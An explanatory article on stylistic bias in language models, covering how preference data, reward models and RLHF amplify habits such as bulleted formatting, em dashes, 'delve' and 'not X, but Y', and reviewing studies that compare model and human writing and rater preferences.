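# Stylistic bias in language models: how their taste in writing departs from people's, and how the gap is measured

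## What stylistic bias means and where preferences enter training

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write in recognisable ways. Readers first notice the bulleted lists and bold phrases, and later particular words and sentence structures. Companies and researchers also use these models to judge writing. A model picks between two answers, and its choices help to train or rank other models. Stylistic bias is the tendency of models to favour some styles of writing more than people do.

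Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method in its title, sets a plain answer about sleeping better beside a heavily formatted one. His formatted answer also contains more advice. In the simpler pair below, the advice stays the same:

> Keep the same bedtime every night, drink no coffee after lunch, and make the bedroom dark and quiet.

> **How to sleep better**
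>
> Good sleep starts with a few simple habits.
>
> - **Keep a schedule:** have the same bedtime every night.
> - **Watch the caffeine:** drink no coffee after lunch.
> - **Prepare the room:** make the bedroom dark and quiet.

Style is how something is said, as distinct from what is said. A style feature is one measurable aspect of style, such as the number of bold phrases or the length in tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process).

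Stylistic bias is a systematic preference for a style that the chosen human comparison group does not share to the same degree. The human baseline is the rate at which a stated group of people chooses the same option on the same texts. Suppose a model that grades answers picks the formatted version over the unformatted one in 80 of 100 pairs. If 80 of 100 readers would pick it too, the model has matched their taste, and the readers may have a good reason, since lists are easy to scan. If the readers split evenly, there is a gap of 30 percentage points to explain.

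Some researchers define bias without reference to readers. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate the qualities of an answer that bear on the task from attributes that don't, such as tone, length and formatting. They call a judge biased if its verdicts shift systematically when only the irrelevant attributes change. They distinguish this from simple error, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36. A judge that accepts "0.11 > 0.9" because the claim appears in bold under a heading is biased.

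This works well for arithmetic, where the right answer doesn't depend on the reader. It works less well for sleep advice, because somebody has to decide in advance that layout is irrelevant, and it may matter to a tired person reading on a phone. With a human baseline, readers make that decision. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model should favour an altered answer about as often as people do, and bases its skew and miscalibration rates on this idea. The drawback is that readers can have bad taste. If people wrongly favour padded answers, a model that favours them equally often counts as unbiased.

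Changing style without changing content is also harder than it sounds. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length with two answers about exercise. Both list the same three benefits, but the long one also mentions jogging, resistance training, cortisol and a figure of 30 minutes a day. Someone may therefore pick the long answer because it includes how much to exercise, not because it is longer.

### Three comparisons

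Claims about models' taste in writing rest on three different comparisons, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One kind of comparison counts how often a feature appears in models' writing and in people's. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") in answers from five commercial models, and found it 2.5 to 9.2 times as dense as in a collection of human community answers, exam responses, student essays and role-play dialogue. The people were responding to different prompts from the models, which may explain some of the gap.

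Another method compares the choices models and people make when shown the same pair of texts. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, these features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1) and a clear positive one with the choices of a model trained to predict human preferences (+0.36).

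The remaining comparison is between what models write and what people want to read, and only readers can supply the evidence. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses votes from Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. It collects pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. Because the collection includes only such pairs, it shows that these votes exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are. Lambert's own reading of Arena is that average users often prefer longer, complete answers to terse ones, which is consistent with the existence of these votes.

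A result from one of these comparisons doesn't establish a result from another. Readers don't necessarily dislike a habit that models overuse relative to human writing. People rarely send each other bulleted lists with bold labels, for example, but many might be glad to get one from a search tool. If nobody trains on a judge's verdicts, the judge can overrate lists without making any model write more of them. And if a judge and a writing model share a habit, the judge may have caused it, or both may have learned it from the same text.

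### How a base model becomes an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers have the model predict the next token over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. When Lambert gives the base model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then moves on to gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

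The choice of pretraining text already affects a model's style. A corpus heavy in forum posts teaches different habits from one heavy in news, and newer corpora include text that earlier models wrote. Even so, base models tend to stay closer to human prose than assistants do. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came out best overall in the English comparison. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their finished counterparts the same human-written openings, from news articles, college essays, fiction and two other kinds of text. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine text, flagged 98.5% of the continuations from finished models and 9.2% of those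 from base models. The detector may simply be tuned to the manner of assistants, so this result doesn't show that base models write like people. A separate count of how much of each text matches long runs of words in older human writing is better evidence on that point. Human continuations matched most, those from base models less, and those from finished models least.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, so it learns their style along with their content. People used to write many of these examples. According to Lambert, output from stronger models has now largely replaced human writing because it is better than what most human writers can provide at scale. One model's stylistic habits can therefore pass to another before preference training begins.

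Preference data comes next. It records which of two or more responses a person or a model chose. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection, drew on over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, with three to five people judging each sample. Choices can also come from Reddit upvotes or AI evaluators, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes. Lambert puts the cost of a single human judgment at about a dollar or more and an AI judgment at under a cent, which explains the appeal of AI data. He describes human data as noisy with little bias, and AI data as biased with little noise.

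Human choices still favor some styles. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models use. When only one of two answers had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. These results don't prove that annotators wanted lists or jargon, because a writer who takes the trouble to structure an answer may also have taken the trouble to get it right. Thoroughness would then be a confounder, a factor linked to both style and quality that makes one look like the effect of the other.

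### From choices to scores, and from scores to habits

A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give a response a score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response beats the other. If response A scores $r_A$ and response B scores $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

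Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. If A is ahead by 0.405, then $e^{-0.405}$ is about 0.667, and 1 divided by 1.667 gives A a 60% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. For each recorded choice, it adjusts the model to give the chosen response a higher probability of winning. If annotators picked the formatted answer in 60% of pairs like the one about sleep, and the versions differed only in formatting, the best fit would be a formatting bonus of 0.405. The 65.5% in the Skywork data would correspond to a bonus of about 0.64 if lists were the only difference between the answers, which they surely weren't. Because the formula doesn't include the reason a response won, any feature that goes along with winning can raise a response's score.

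Disagreement among annotators seems to make this worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models tend to learn spurious cues, such as text format, when the training pairs express opposite preferences. Developers can also overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to counter that tendency, penalised length and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a longer right one.

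In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. In theory, the best model under this rule multiplies the starting odds between two answers by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. Suppose the formatting bonus is 0.405 and the starting model writes the two sleep answers equally often. With β = 1, the formatted answer's share rises to 60%, which matches the annotators' rate. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 57, and the share rises to 98%. Real training runs don't reach this theoretical optimum, but training to raise a score can still push formatting past the rate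 at which people chose it.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the recorded choices. Lambert gives a single example of its effect, comparing Tülu 3 70B's answers to a question about what RLHF is before and after this step. Before DPO, the model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. Afterwards, it gave similar information at greater length, in numbered lists with bold labels, even though this variant of DPO was designed to control length. Peng and colleagues tracked the construction they studied through the training stages of several openly released models and found that both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation tended to make it more frequent.

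The later stages of training don't affect every habit the same way in every model. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes in text from models that had been explicitly told to avoid them. GPT-4.1 still produced 9.10 per thousand words, while the newer GPT-5.4 produced 0.29 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced none. Differences this large suggest choices made after pretraining, though the companies also use different data, tokenizers and default instructions.

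Preferences also enter through LLM judges, which are language models that compare or grade responses in place of a person. (The term "preference model" covers both LLM judges and reward models.) Their verdicts can be used as preference data, which brings their taste directly into training. The verdicts can also be used to rank finished models or help developers decide which version to release, so a judge's taste can have an effect even when nobody trains on its verdicts. Lambert mentions that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, chose a version that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over the ones that LLM judges scored highest.

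Judges differ in their stylistic preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on answers with added length. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer version (+0.44 and +0.40), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). Peng and colleagues took sentences where the context gave no reason for a "not X, but Y" and had two newer judges compare each with a version that left out the rejected X. Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured keeping the contrast, with an average of 0.630 where 0.5 is a tie, and GPT-6.1-sol barely favoured it, at 0.519. Neither judge's preference changed noticeably when the context did call for the contrast. One weakness is that Claude Sonnet 5.5 also labelled which contrasts were needed, though the researchers audited its labels. Calling these model preferences biases would also require knowing which version Chinese readers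 would pick.

### Which people

The baseline depends on who the readers are. For four of their five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. The participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English, had approval rates of at least 99% and had passed the site's assessment for AI tasks. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers asked them to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify each choice in writing. Someone skimming an answer without such instructions might well choose differently.

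People also agree less about style. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) reports high agreement between annotators (0.779) on which of two texts better answered a prompt, and lower agreement on which better matched a given writer's style. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) likens building a preference dataset to running a survey, because annotators weigh accuracy, conciseness and tone differently, and a narrow selection of annotators biases any model trained on the dataset.

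The average of even a broad sample can hide disagreement between readers. Suppose half of all readers want bullet points in every answer and the other half never want them. A model that uses bullet points in a random half of its answers matches the 50% baseline, but gives each reader the wrong format half the time. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference models do better when given a description of the individual user. Without one, the models favoured verbose and confident language. With a full profile of the user's values and style preferences, the best model picked the right answer less than 75% of the time, compared with more than 99% when given only the relevant preferences. The users and answers were synthetic, so the test measures how well models follow stated tastes, not how real tastes are distributed.

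Professional annotators working from a long instruction document make many of the choices used to train commercial models. Lambert lists it as an open question whether these annotators follow the instructions or their own values.

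## How model prose differs from human prose: The Economist's comparison

In July 2026 The Economist, a British weekly newspaper, compared language models' writing with its own articles, which it chose because it knew people had written them and readers would recognise the prose. Its article, *How to spot AI writing*, also ran in the Hindustan Times. The newspaper gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the AI-generated summaries that accompany some of its articles, and asked each model to write a version of the article without consulting the web. The whole collection came to 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. Because any differences might reflect The Economist's own habits, it also compared the models' text with reporting from CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post, and with excerpts from hit novels published between 1950 and 2022.

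The models no longer use "delve", and they use "tapestry" less often. They now overuse long, ordinary words such as "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences". They also use more rare words than people do ("interdependence", "reindustrialisation"), more scientific terms ("parameter", "methodology") and more nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs, such as "expansion" from "expand". All four models write this way, Gemini and Claude most of all. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people draw on a larger vocabulary than models. Both findings can be true because a model can choose rarer words than a reporter would but repeat them across articles.

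Punctuation varied more between models. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, while ChatGPT used markedly fewer than the human writers or any other model. As a group, the models used fewer commas and semicolons than people and hardly any parentheses. They wrote long sentences and few short ones, and the word they overused most was "and". ChatGPT and Claude used "not X but Y", "not only X but also Y" and groups of three more often per 1,000 sentences than people, Gemini or Grok did.

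The study's design may explain some of these differences. The models worked from summaries, which leave out most of an article's quotations, and without web access they could only invent replacements. The Economist itself attributes part of the missing punctuation to the lack of quoted experts. Comparing the models with other newspapers doesn't remove this problem, because those reporters could interview experts too. Since a model wrote the summaries, some of the Latinate vocabulary may already have been in the prompt.

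### How an overuse ratio works

Researchers usually express this kind of difference as an overuse ratio:

$$\text{overuse ratio} = \frac{\text{rate in the model's text}}{\text{rate in human text}}$$

Suppose a set of human articles has 20 em dashes in 40,000 words, or 5 per 10,000, and a model's articles have 45 in 60,000 words, or 7.5 per 10,000. The ratio is 7.5 / 5 = 1.5, so the model uses em dashes 1.5 times as often as the human writers. A ratio below 1 would mean the model uses them less often.

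Counts per 1,000 sentences make a writer of long sentences appear to use any construction somewhat more often than counts per word would. If the model's sentences average 25 words and the human ones 20, a construction that both use equally often per word will appear 1.25 times as often per sentence in the model's text.

The mix of genres can distort the comparison more. Suppose people and a model both use "not X but Y" 30 times per 10,000 words in speeches and twice in news reports. If half of the human words come from speeches and half from news reports, the overall human rate is 16. If speeches make up 90% of the model's words, its rate is 27.2, and the ratio is 1.7 even though both use the construction equally often within each genre. Findings from one genre may also not hold in another. In scientific writing, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found conjunctions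 more typical of human texts than of models' texts, whereas The Economist found that models overuse the most common conjunction.

Very rare phrases produce the largest ratios. If people write a phrase once in a million words and a model writes it 100 times, the ratio is 100, but the phrase would appear in about one in ten of the model's 1,000-word articles. If people never use the phrase, the ratio is undefined.

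### Grammar before and after instruction tuning

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024, published in the journal PNAS in 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues controlled for topic and genre by comparing how people and models continued the same texts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, which included academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave the first passage to six models and asked each for 500 more words. They removed texts for which any model refused or gave an unusable answer, which left 8,290. To compare the models' continuations with the original second passages, they counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, including passives, hedges and various types of clause.

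GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. The paper's example has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." GPT-4o also used nominalisations 2.1 times as often as people did, which fits what The Economist found two years later with newer models. It used the passive without a named agent ("the window was broken") about half as often as people did.

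Reinhart and colleagues compared base versions of Meta's Llama 3 with instruction-tuned versions, the finished assistants. The base versions used most features at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned versions departed from those rates in much the same direction as GPT-4o, and larger models came no closer to human writing than smaller ones. The researchers explicitly asked the tuned models to match the passage's style, tone and diction, but gave the base models only the passage. That request should have brought the tuned models closer to the human text, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The developers don't publish the details of their tuning, so the researchers couldn't tell which part of it was responsible.

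Some of the ratios in their word counts are misleading. Llama 3 8B, a base model, used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, mostly because one document repeated the name 308 times. Its instruction-tuned counterpart used "continuation" at 52 times the human rate because its answers sometimes opened by introducing "the continuation of the text". Counting the share of documents that contain a word would fix the first problem but not the second, which comes from the prompt. GPT-4o's ratio of 155 for "tapestry" is less misleading, because the word appeared in 23% of the model's outputs, across genres where a human writer would seldom use it.

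The same grammatical pattern appears with a very different prompt. *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing Across Genres* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) analysed texts from 11 older models, which were given little more than a title and were not asked to imitate anyone. Nominalisations and "that" clauses used as subjects were again among the most overused features, especially in the chat versions. Yet genre affected style more than the writer did, and on average a model's recipe was closer in style to a human recipe than to the same model's poem.

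A ratio near 1 can also hide a difference. In the same study, the most useful feature for telling human from model text was the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Models and people had similar averages, but human texts clustered more tightly around theirs. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* accounts for ordinary human variation by comparing two consecutive passages from the same human text. It divides the average gap between model and human by the standard error of the differences between those human passages. A gap that looks large as a ratio may be small compared with the differences within people's own writing.

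Despite these complications, the features do separate model text from human text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on Biber's features alone. In every register (type of writing) tested, the classifier's AUC was above 0.9, which means that, given a random model text and a random human one, it would rate the model text as the more machine-like of the two over 90% of the time.

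### Markers that come and go

The features that readers recognise in model prose change faster than its grammar. "Delve", which human raters may have taught models to overuse, had faded by the time of The Economist's study. According to The Economist, ChatGPT used an em dash in almost every sentence until recently. OpenAI posted a joking apology for "ruining the em dash", as the Star Tribune reported, and trained ChatGPT to leave it out on request.

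More recent ratios come from *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by Graphite, a marketing firm that sells search optimisation. The study compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles on the same topics from nine models. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the comparison, used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, a ratio of 0.12. Claude Opus 5 was close to the human rate, whereas The Economist had found Claude above it. The two studies used different human articles and perhaps different versions of Claude. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

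Avoiding well-known tells doesn't make the rest of a model's prose more human. Astra used a group of them, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than people do, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often. Claude Opus 5 wrote comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" at 82 times the human rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often as people do. About 65% of the tells that Druck found were specific to one family of models. The linguist Karolina Rudnicka similarly found that texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini differed much as texts by separate authors do, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*.

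Druck's figures don't support The Economist's conclusion that AI writing gets closer to human prose with every update. Claude Opus 5's overall distribution of words was closer to that of human writing than Claude Opus 4's, but GPT-6 Astra's was further away than the much older GPT-4.1's. The figures deserve some caution because they come from a commercial firm, Graphite, though it has made the articles and the list of tells available for others to check.

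The same markers have spread on the web. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, studied nearly half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The style counts include only pages published after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The rates below are uses per 10,000 words, averaged over six months.

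| Marker | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 5.79 | 4.20 | 6.30 | 11.19 |
| Oxford comma | 34.04 | 42.57 | 48.35 | 55.51 |
| "AI vocabulary" | 11.94 | 21.42 | 24.79 | 26.02 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.87 | 1.88 | 2.52 | 2.36 |

From early 2023 to early 2026, the rates of em dashes and AI vocabulary both roughly doubled. From late 2023 to early 2026, the em dash rate rose by a factor of 2.7 and the vocabulary rate by only 1.2, because most of the increase in vocabulary happened within 2023. The earliest sample could contain only pages a few months old, so it may have had an unusual mix of sites. The vocabulary list also includes "key", "significant" and "essential", which people have always used often.

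These pages mix human and machine writing, so the figures can't be read as rates for models. In the July 2026 sample, a detector flagged over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release as showing signs of AI authorship. Old pages also stay online, which may be why em dashes were still rising on the web after ChatGPT had largely stopped using them. People may also have changed their own habits. Brewster (2026) counted em dashes in 1,276 essays from Substack, a newsletter platform. The rate in top essays rose from about one per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five in 2026. The counts alone are not enough to tell whether the writers used a model or had come to like the dash. Either way, the same model text would have a lower overuse ratio against a human baseline from 2026 than against one from 2021.

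### "Not X, but Y" in eight genres

Peng and colleagues counted "not X, but Y" in Mandarin. In English, whether models overuse it depends heavily on genre, according to the preprint *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026). Epanorthosis is the classical name for a speaker's correction of what they have just said. Boggia looked for a narrower modern form, "not X, but Y" and its close relatives, in short texts from three Claude models of different sizes, and divided each rate by the human rate for the same genre. The rates here are per 10,000 words.

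| Genre | Human | Claude models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| News | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Promotional text | no baseline | 26.4 | none |

Boggia's news figure seems to conflict with The Economist's finding that Claude uses such constructions more than people do. But his human-written news came from Wikinews, whose plain reports contain less argument than The Economist's articles. The essays he studied, where the ratio was 1.3, may be a better match.

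Only the results for speeches (p = 0.03) and informal answers (p = 0.05) reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Boggia ran seven tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Seven independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time, and he accepts that neither result would survive a strict correction. The human speeches were by Lincoln, Jefferson and others of their era, so the ratio compares a modern model with old-fashioned oratory. The models included in the average also differed widely. Haiku, the smallest, matched the human rate, while Sonnet and Opus reached 37 and 46.

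The detector, the program that counts the constructions, may also skew the comparison. When Boggia checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of its hits in model text were genuine corrections, compared with only 17% in human text, because people mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. If the English detector had the same error rates, the 1.3 hits in the models' informal answers would contain about 1.1 genuine corrections, and the 8.2 human hits about 1.4. Most of the models' apparent underuse would vanish, while their overuse in speeches would grow from about twofold to about elevenfold. These figures show how far a detector's mistakes could move the ratio, but they aren't reliable estimates, because the Italian check included only 26 passages from models and accuracy varied by genre.

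Boggia also tried to reduce the habit, this time in Italian, by adding one line to the prompt that asked for affirmative phrasing. The rate fell from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in essays. His human reference texts, by a handful of authors, had rates of about 14 and 12 respectively. The rate in promotional text fell by about half, but there were so few texts that the drop could easily have been chance.

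Training gave mixed results. Boggia worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and added an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched off or scaled down. Direct preference optimisation on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain versions raised the rate slightly, from 60.3 to 68.9. Supervised fine-tuning on the plain versions from a larger set of 797 pairs lowered it from 75.4 to 1.7, well below the human rate. Boggia then varied the adapter's strength. At three-quarters strength, the rate in essays was 12.3, almost exactly the human rate, but the rate in speeches had already dropped to zero at half strength. At quarter strength, the rate in promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0. There were only six prompts, with six answers to each, and Boggia inspected the texts informally but did not measure whether they had kept their content.

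He aims throughout to match the human rate in each genre, because he thinks some corrections are useful and a model should keep some of them. This gives developers a numerical target, but it assumes that people want as many corrections from a chatbot as from Lincoln. Some readers may enjoy more of them, and others may be tired of the construction however rarely it appears. The counts don't show which is true, because nobody asked readers which version they prefer.

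## Whether human raters taught models to overuse words such as “delve”

In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that models might overuse "delve" because they picked it up from the people who rate answers during training, as the word is more common in varieties of English such as Nigerian English. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University have since run two studies on whether raters are responsible.

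### How the first study found its words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, began with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They compared how often each word appeared in 2020 and in 2024, and found about 7,300 significant increases. The two researchers separately reviewed the words with the largest increases and removed those they could explain, such as "omicron", stopping when they had 50 unexplained words.

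An unexplained increase in a word's use may have nothing to do with language models, so the researchers also had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. They kept only the 21 words that ChatGPT used significantly more than the human authors had, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores". In PubMed, "delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words, and in ChatGPT's abstracts the rate was 183.

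### Other possible causes

ChatGPT might have been reproducing the word frequencies in its training text. OpenAI doesn't publish that text, so Juzek and Ward checked some likely sources: Wikipedia, scientific preprints and a collection made up mostly of news. The highest rate of "delves" in any of them was 3.2 per million.

They also searched the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different national varieties, and found none in which the 21 words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against Hern's suggestion, because most of the collections contain about a million words, and "delve" appears about once per million words in Wikipedia. Even if a variety used the word three times as often, its collection would contain only about three examples.

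To test whether the design of the models was responsible for the overused words, the researchers ran the human and ChatGPT abstracts through two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and measured how well each version predicted the text. Higher scores mean the text was harder to predict.

| Abstracts | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

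The base model predicted the human and ChatGPT abstracts about equally well, while the chat model predicted ChatGPT's distinctly better. Because the two models share an architecture, Juzek and Ward concluded that architecture was probably not the main cause, and that fine-tuning and RLHF, which only the chat model had undergone, were more likely causes. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two stages, and ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in more than the 21 words. The pattern was also weaker in Llama 3, whose chat version gave the two sets almost the same score (1.174 and 1.165).

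### Why "delve" was different

Juzek and Ward then had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none, and asked 201 participants in India which they preferred. Overall, the participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference wasn't significant.

While preparing the pairs, the researchers had noticed that ChatGPT kept putting "delve" in the first sentence, so they analysed the 15 pairs with such an opening separately from the other 15. In these pairs, participants chose the version without the overused words about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the other pairs, they chose the version with the overused words about 52% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance.

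The researchers suspect that participants had heard about "delve" as a sign of AI writing and had become wary of it. A flaw in the materials may also have put people off, because forcing ChatGPT to use particular words produced sentences such as "These findings surpass previous knowledge and highlight the advancements in comprehending the relationship". But both groups of pairs had this flaw, so it doesn't easily explain why participants disliked only the ones that opened with "delve". With about 300 ratings in each group, the study was too small to detect a preference of two or three percentage points.

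In the same test, OpenAI's newer GPT-4o-mini used "delves" 23 times per million words, down from 183, but "underscores" 1,049 times, up from 60. Developers or raters may have reacted to the notorious "delve" and ignored other overused words, although differences in the prompts may also have contributed. Later models have largely stopped using "delve", as *Beyond Via* (2026) also reports.

### The second experiment

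Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, fixed several of these problems. They first compared the base and Instruct versions of a small model, Llama 3.2-3B. Unlike the base version, the Instruct version has had preference training. Each version continued the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, producing more than two million words. Juzek and Ward counted different forms of a word, such as "delve" and "delves", as one word and looked for words that the Instruct version used significantly more often.

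"Nuanced" showed the largest proportional increase, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, followed by the verb "nuance" and "firstly". "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. A rate of 0.6 is only one or two uses in the whole collection, and "radar" made the list only because a few of the abstracts were about radar. But the Instruct version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did.

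For the experiment, the researchers needed abstracts that differed in these words without using ChatGPT to force them in. They reduced 50 other abstracts to keywords and had the Instruct version write 500 abstracts of about 100 words from each set. They discarded any that contained one of the 21 words from the first study, including "delve". They scored each remaining abstract by adding up how much more common each of its words had become, so a word that had become ten times as common counted far more than one that had risen by 2%. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, at nearly equal length.

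Technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries there where English is an official or widely used language. About 90% lived in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Their average age was 30. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs, with the two versions in random positions, and chose the one they preferred overall. The researchers excluded 187 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and analysed 4,039 choices.

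Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Juzek and Ward report the difference as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats all the choices as independent, even though each participant made about 19 of them. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same 52.4%, but they tested that figure against zero instead of 50%. Its standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 56%. The experiment therefore suggests a slight preference but doesn't firmly establish one.

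The study also doesn't show that the words caused the preference. Llama wrote the two versions of each abstract independently, so they may also have differed in sentence structure or in which findings they stressed. The researchers checked the pairs and found no clear pattern of such differences. They recruited nobody from richer countries, so they can't say whether raters in Africa like these words more than the mostly Western critics of "delve" do.

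Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison and say it needs more data. They suggest that "nuanced", like "delve", may have caught participants' attention and put them off.

### Can a slight preference produce heavy overuse?

Suppose that the 52.4% is accurate and that Meta's raters had the same preference. If Llama had faithfully learned their taste, it would use these words only slightly more than before. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% chance of winning corresponds to a bonus of

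$$\ln\frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096$$

In theory, RLHF with a drift penalty of weight β would multiply the odds of the favoured version by $e^{0.096/\beta}$. The last column below assumes that the model wrote both versions equally often before training.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of the favoured version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.03 | 25 | 96% |

With β = 1, a rare word that marks the favoured version becomes about 10% more common. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, and one round of training would need a β slightly below 0.03 to produce that increase. Repeated training could also produce it, since four rounds with β = 0.1, each starting from the previous round's model, would multiply the word's odds by about 47.

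A small preference could therefore produce a large overuse if training amplified it. Juzek and Ward propose the same mechanism, and cite earlier work on bold type and emoji in which slight differences in preference data led to substantial differences in a model's behaviour. But the calculation favours this theory because it attributes the whole preference to "underscore", although the versions differed in many words, and assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum.

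The explanation also fails for "nuanced". Enlarging raters' slight dislike of the word should have made it rarer, but no word increased more. Meta's raters may have liked "nuanced" before it became known as an AI word, or something other than their choices may have made it common.

### Whether the original raters had stronger preferences

The participants may not have behaved like commercial raters. Juzek and Ward paid an average of $15 an hour in both studies, whereas companies often use underpaid workers under time pressure. A rater hurrying through an unfamiliar scientific text might take a word like "intricate" as a sign of quality. If so, the original raters may have favoured such words much more often than 52.4% of the time, and the models would have exaggerated that preference less. The second experiment excluded people who rushed or failed attention checks, and they may have been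 the participants most likely to judge this way. A general liking for familiar wording, known as typicality bias, is a less obvious explanation, since most of these words were rare.

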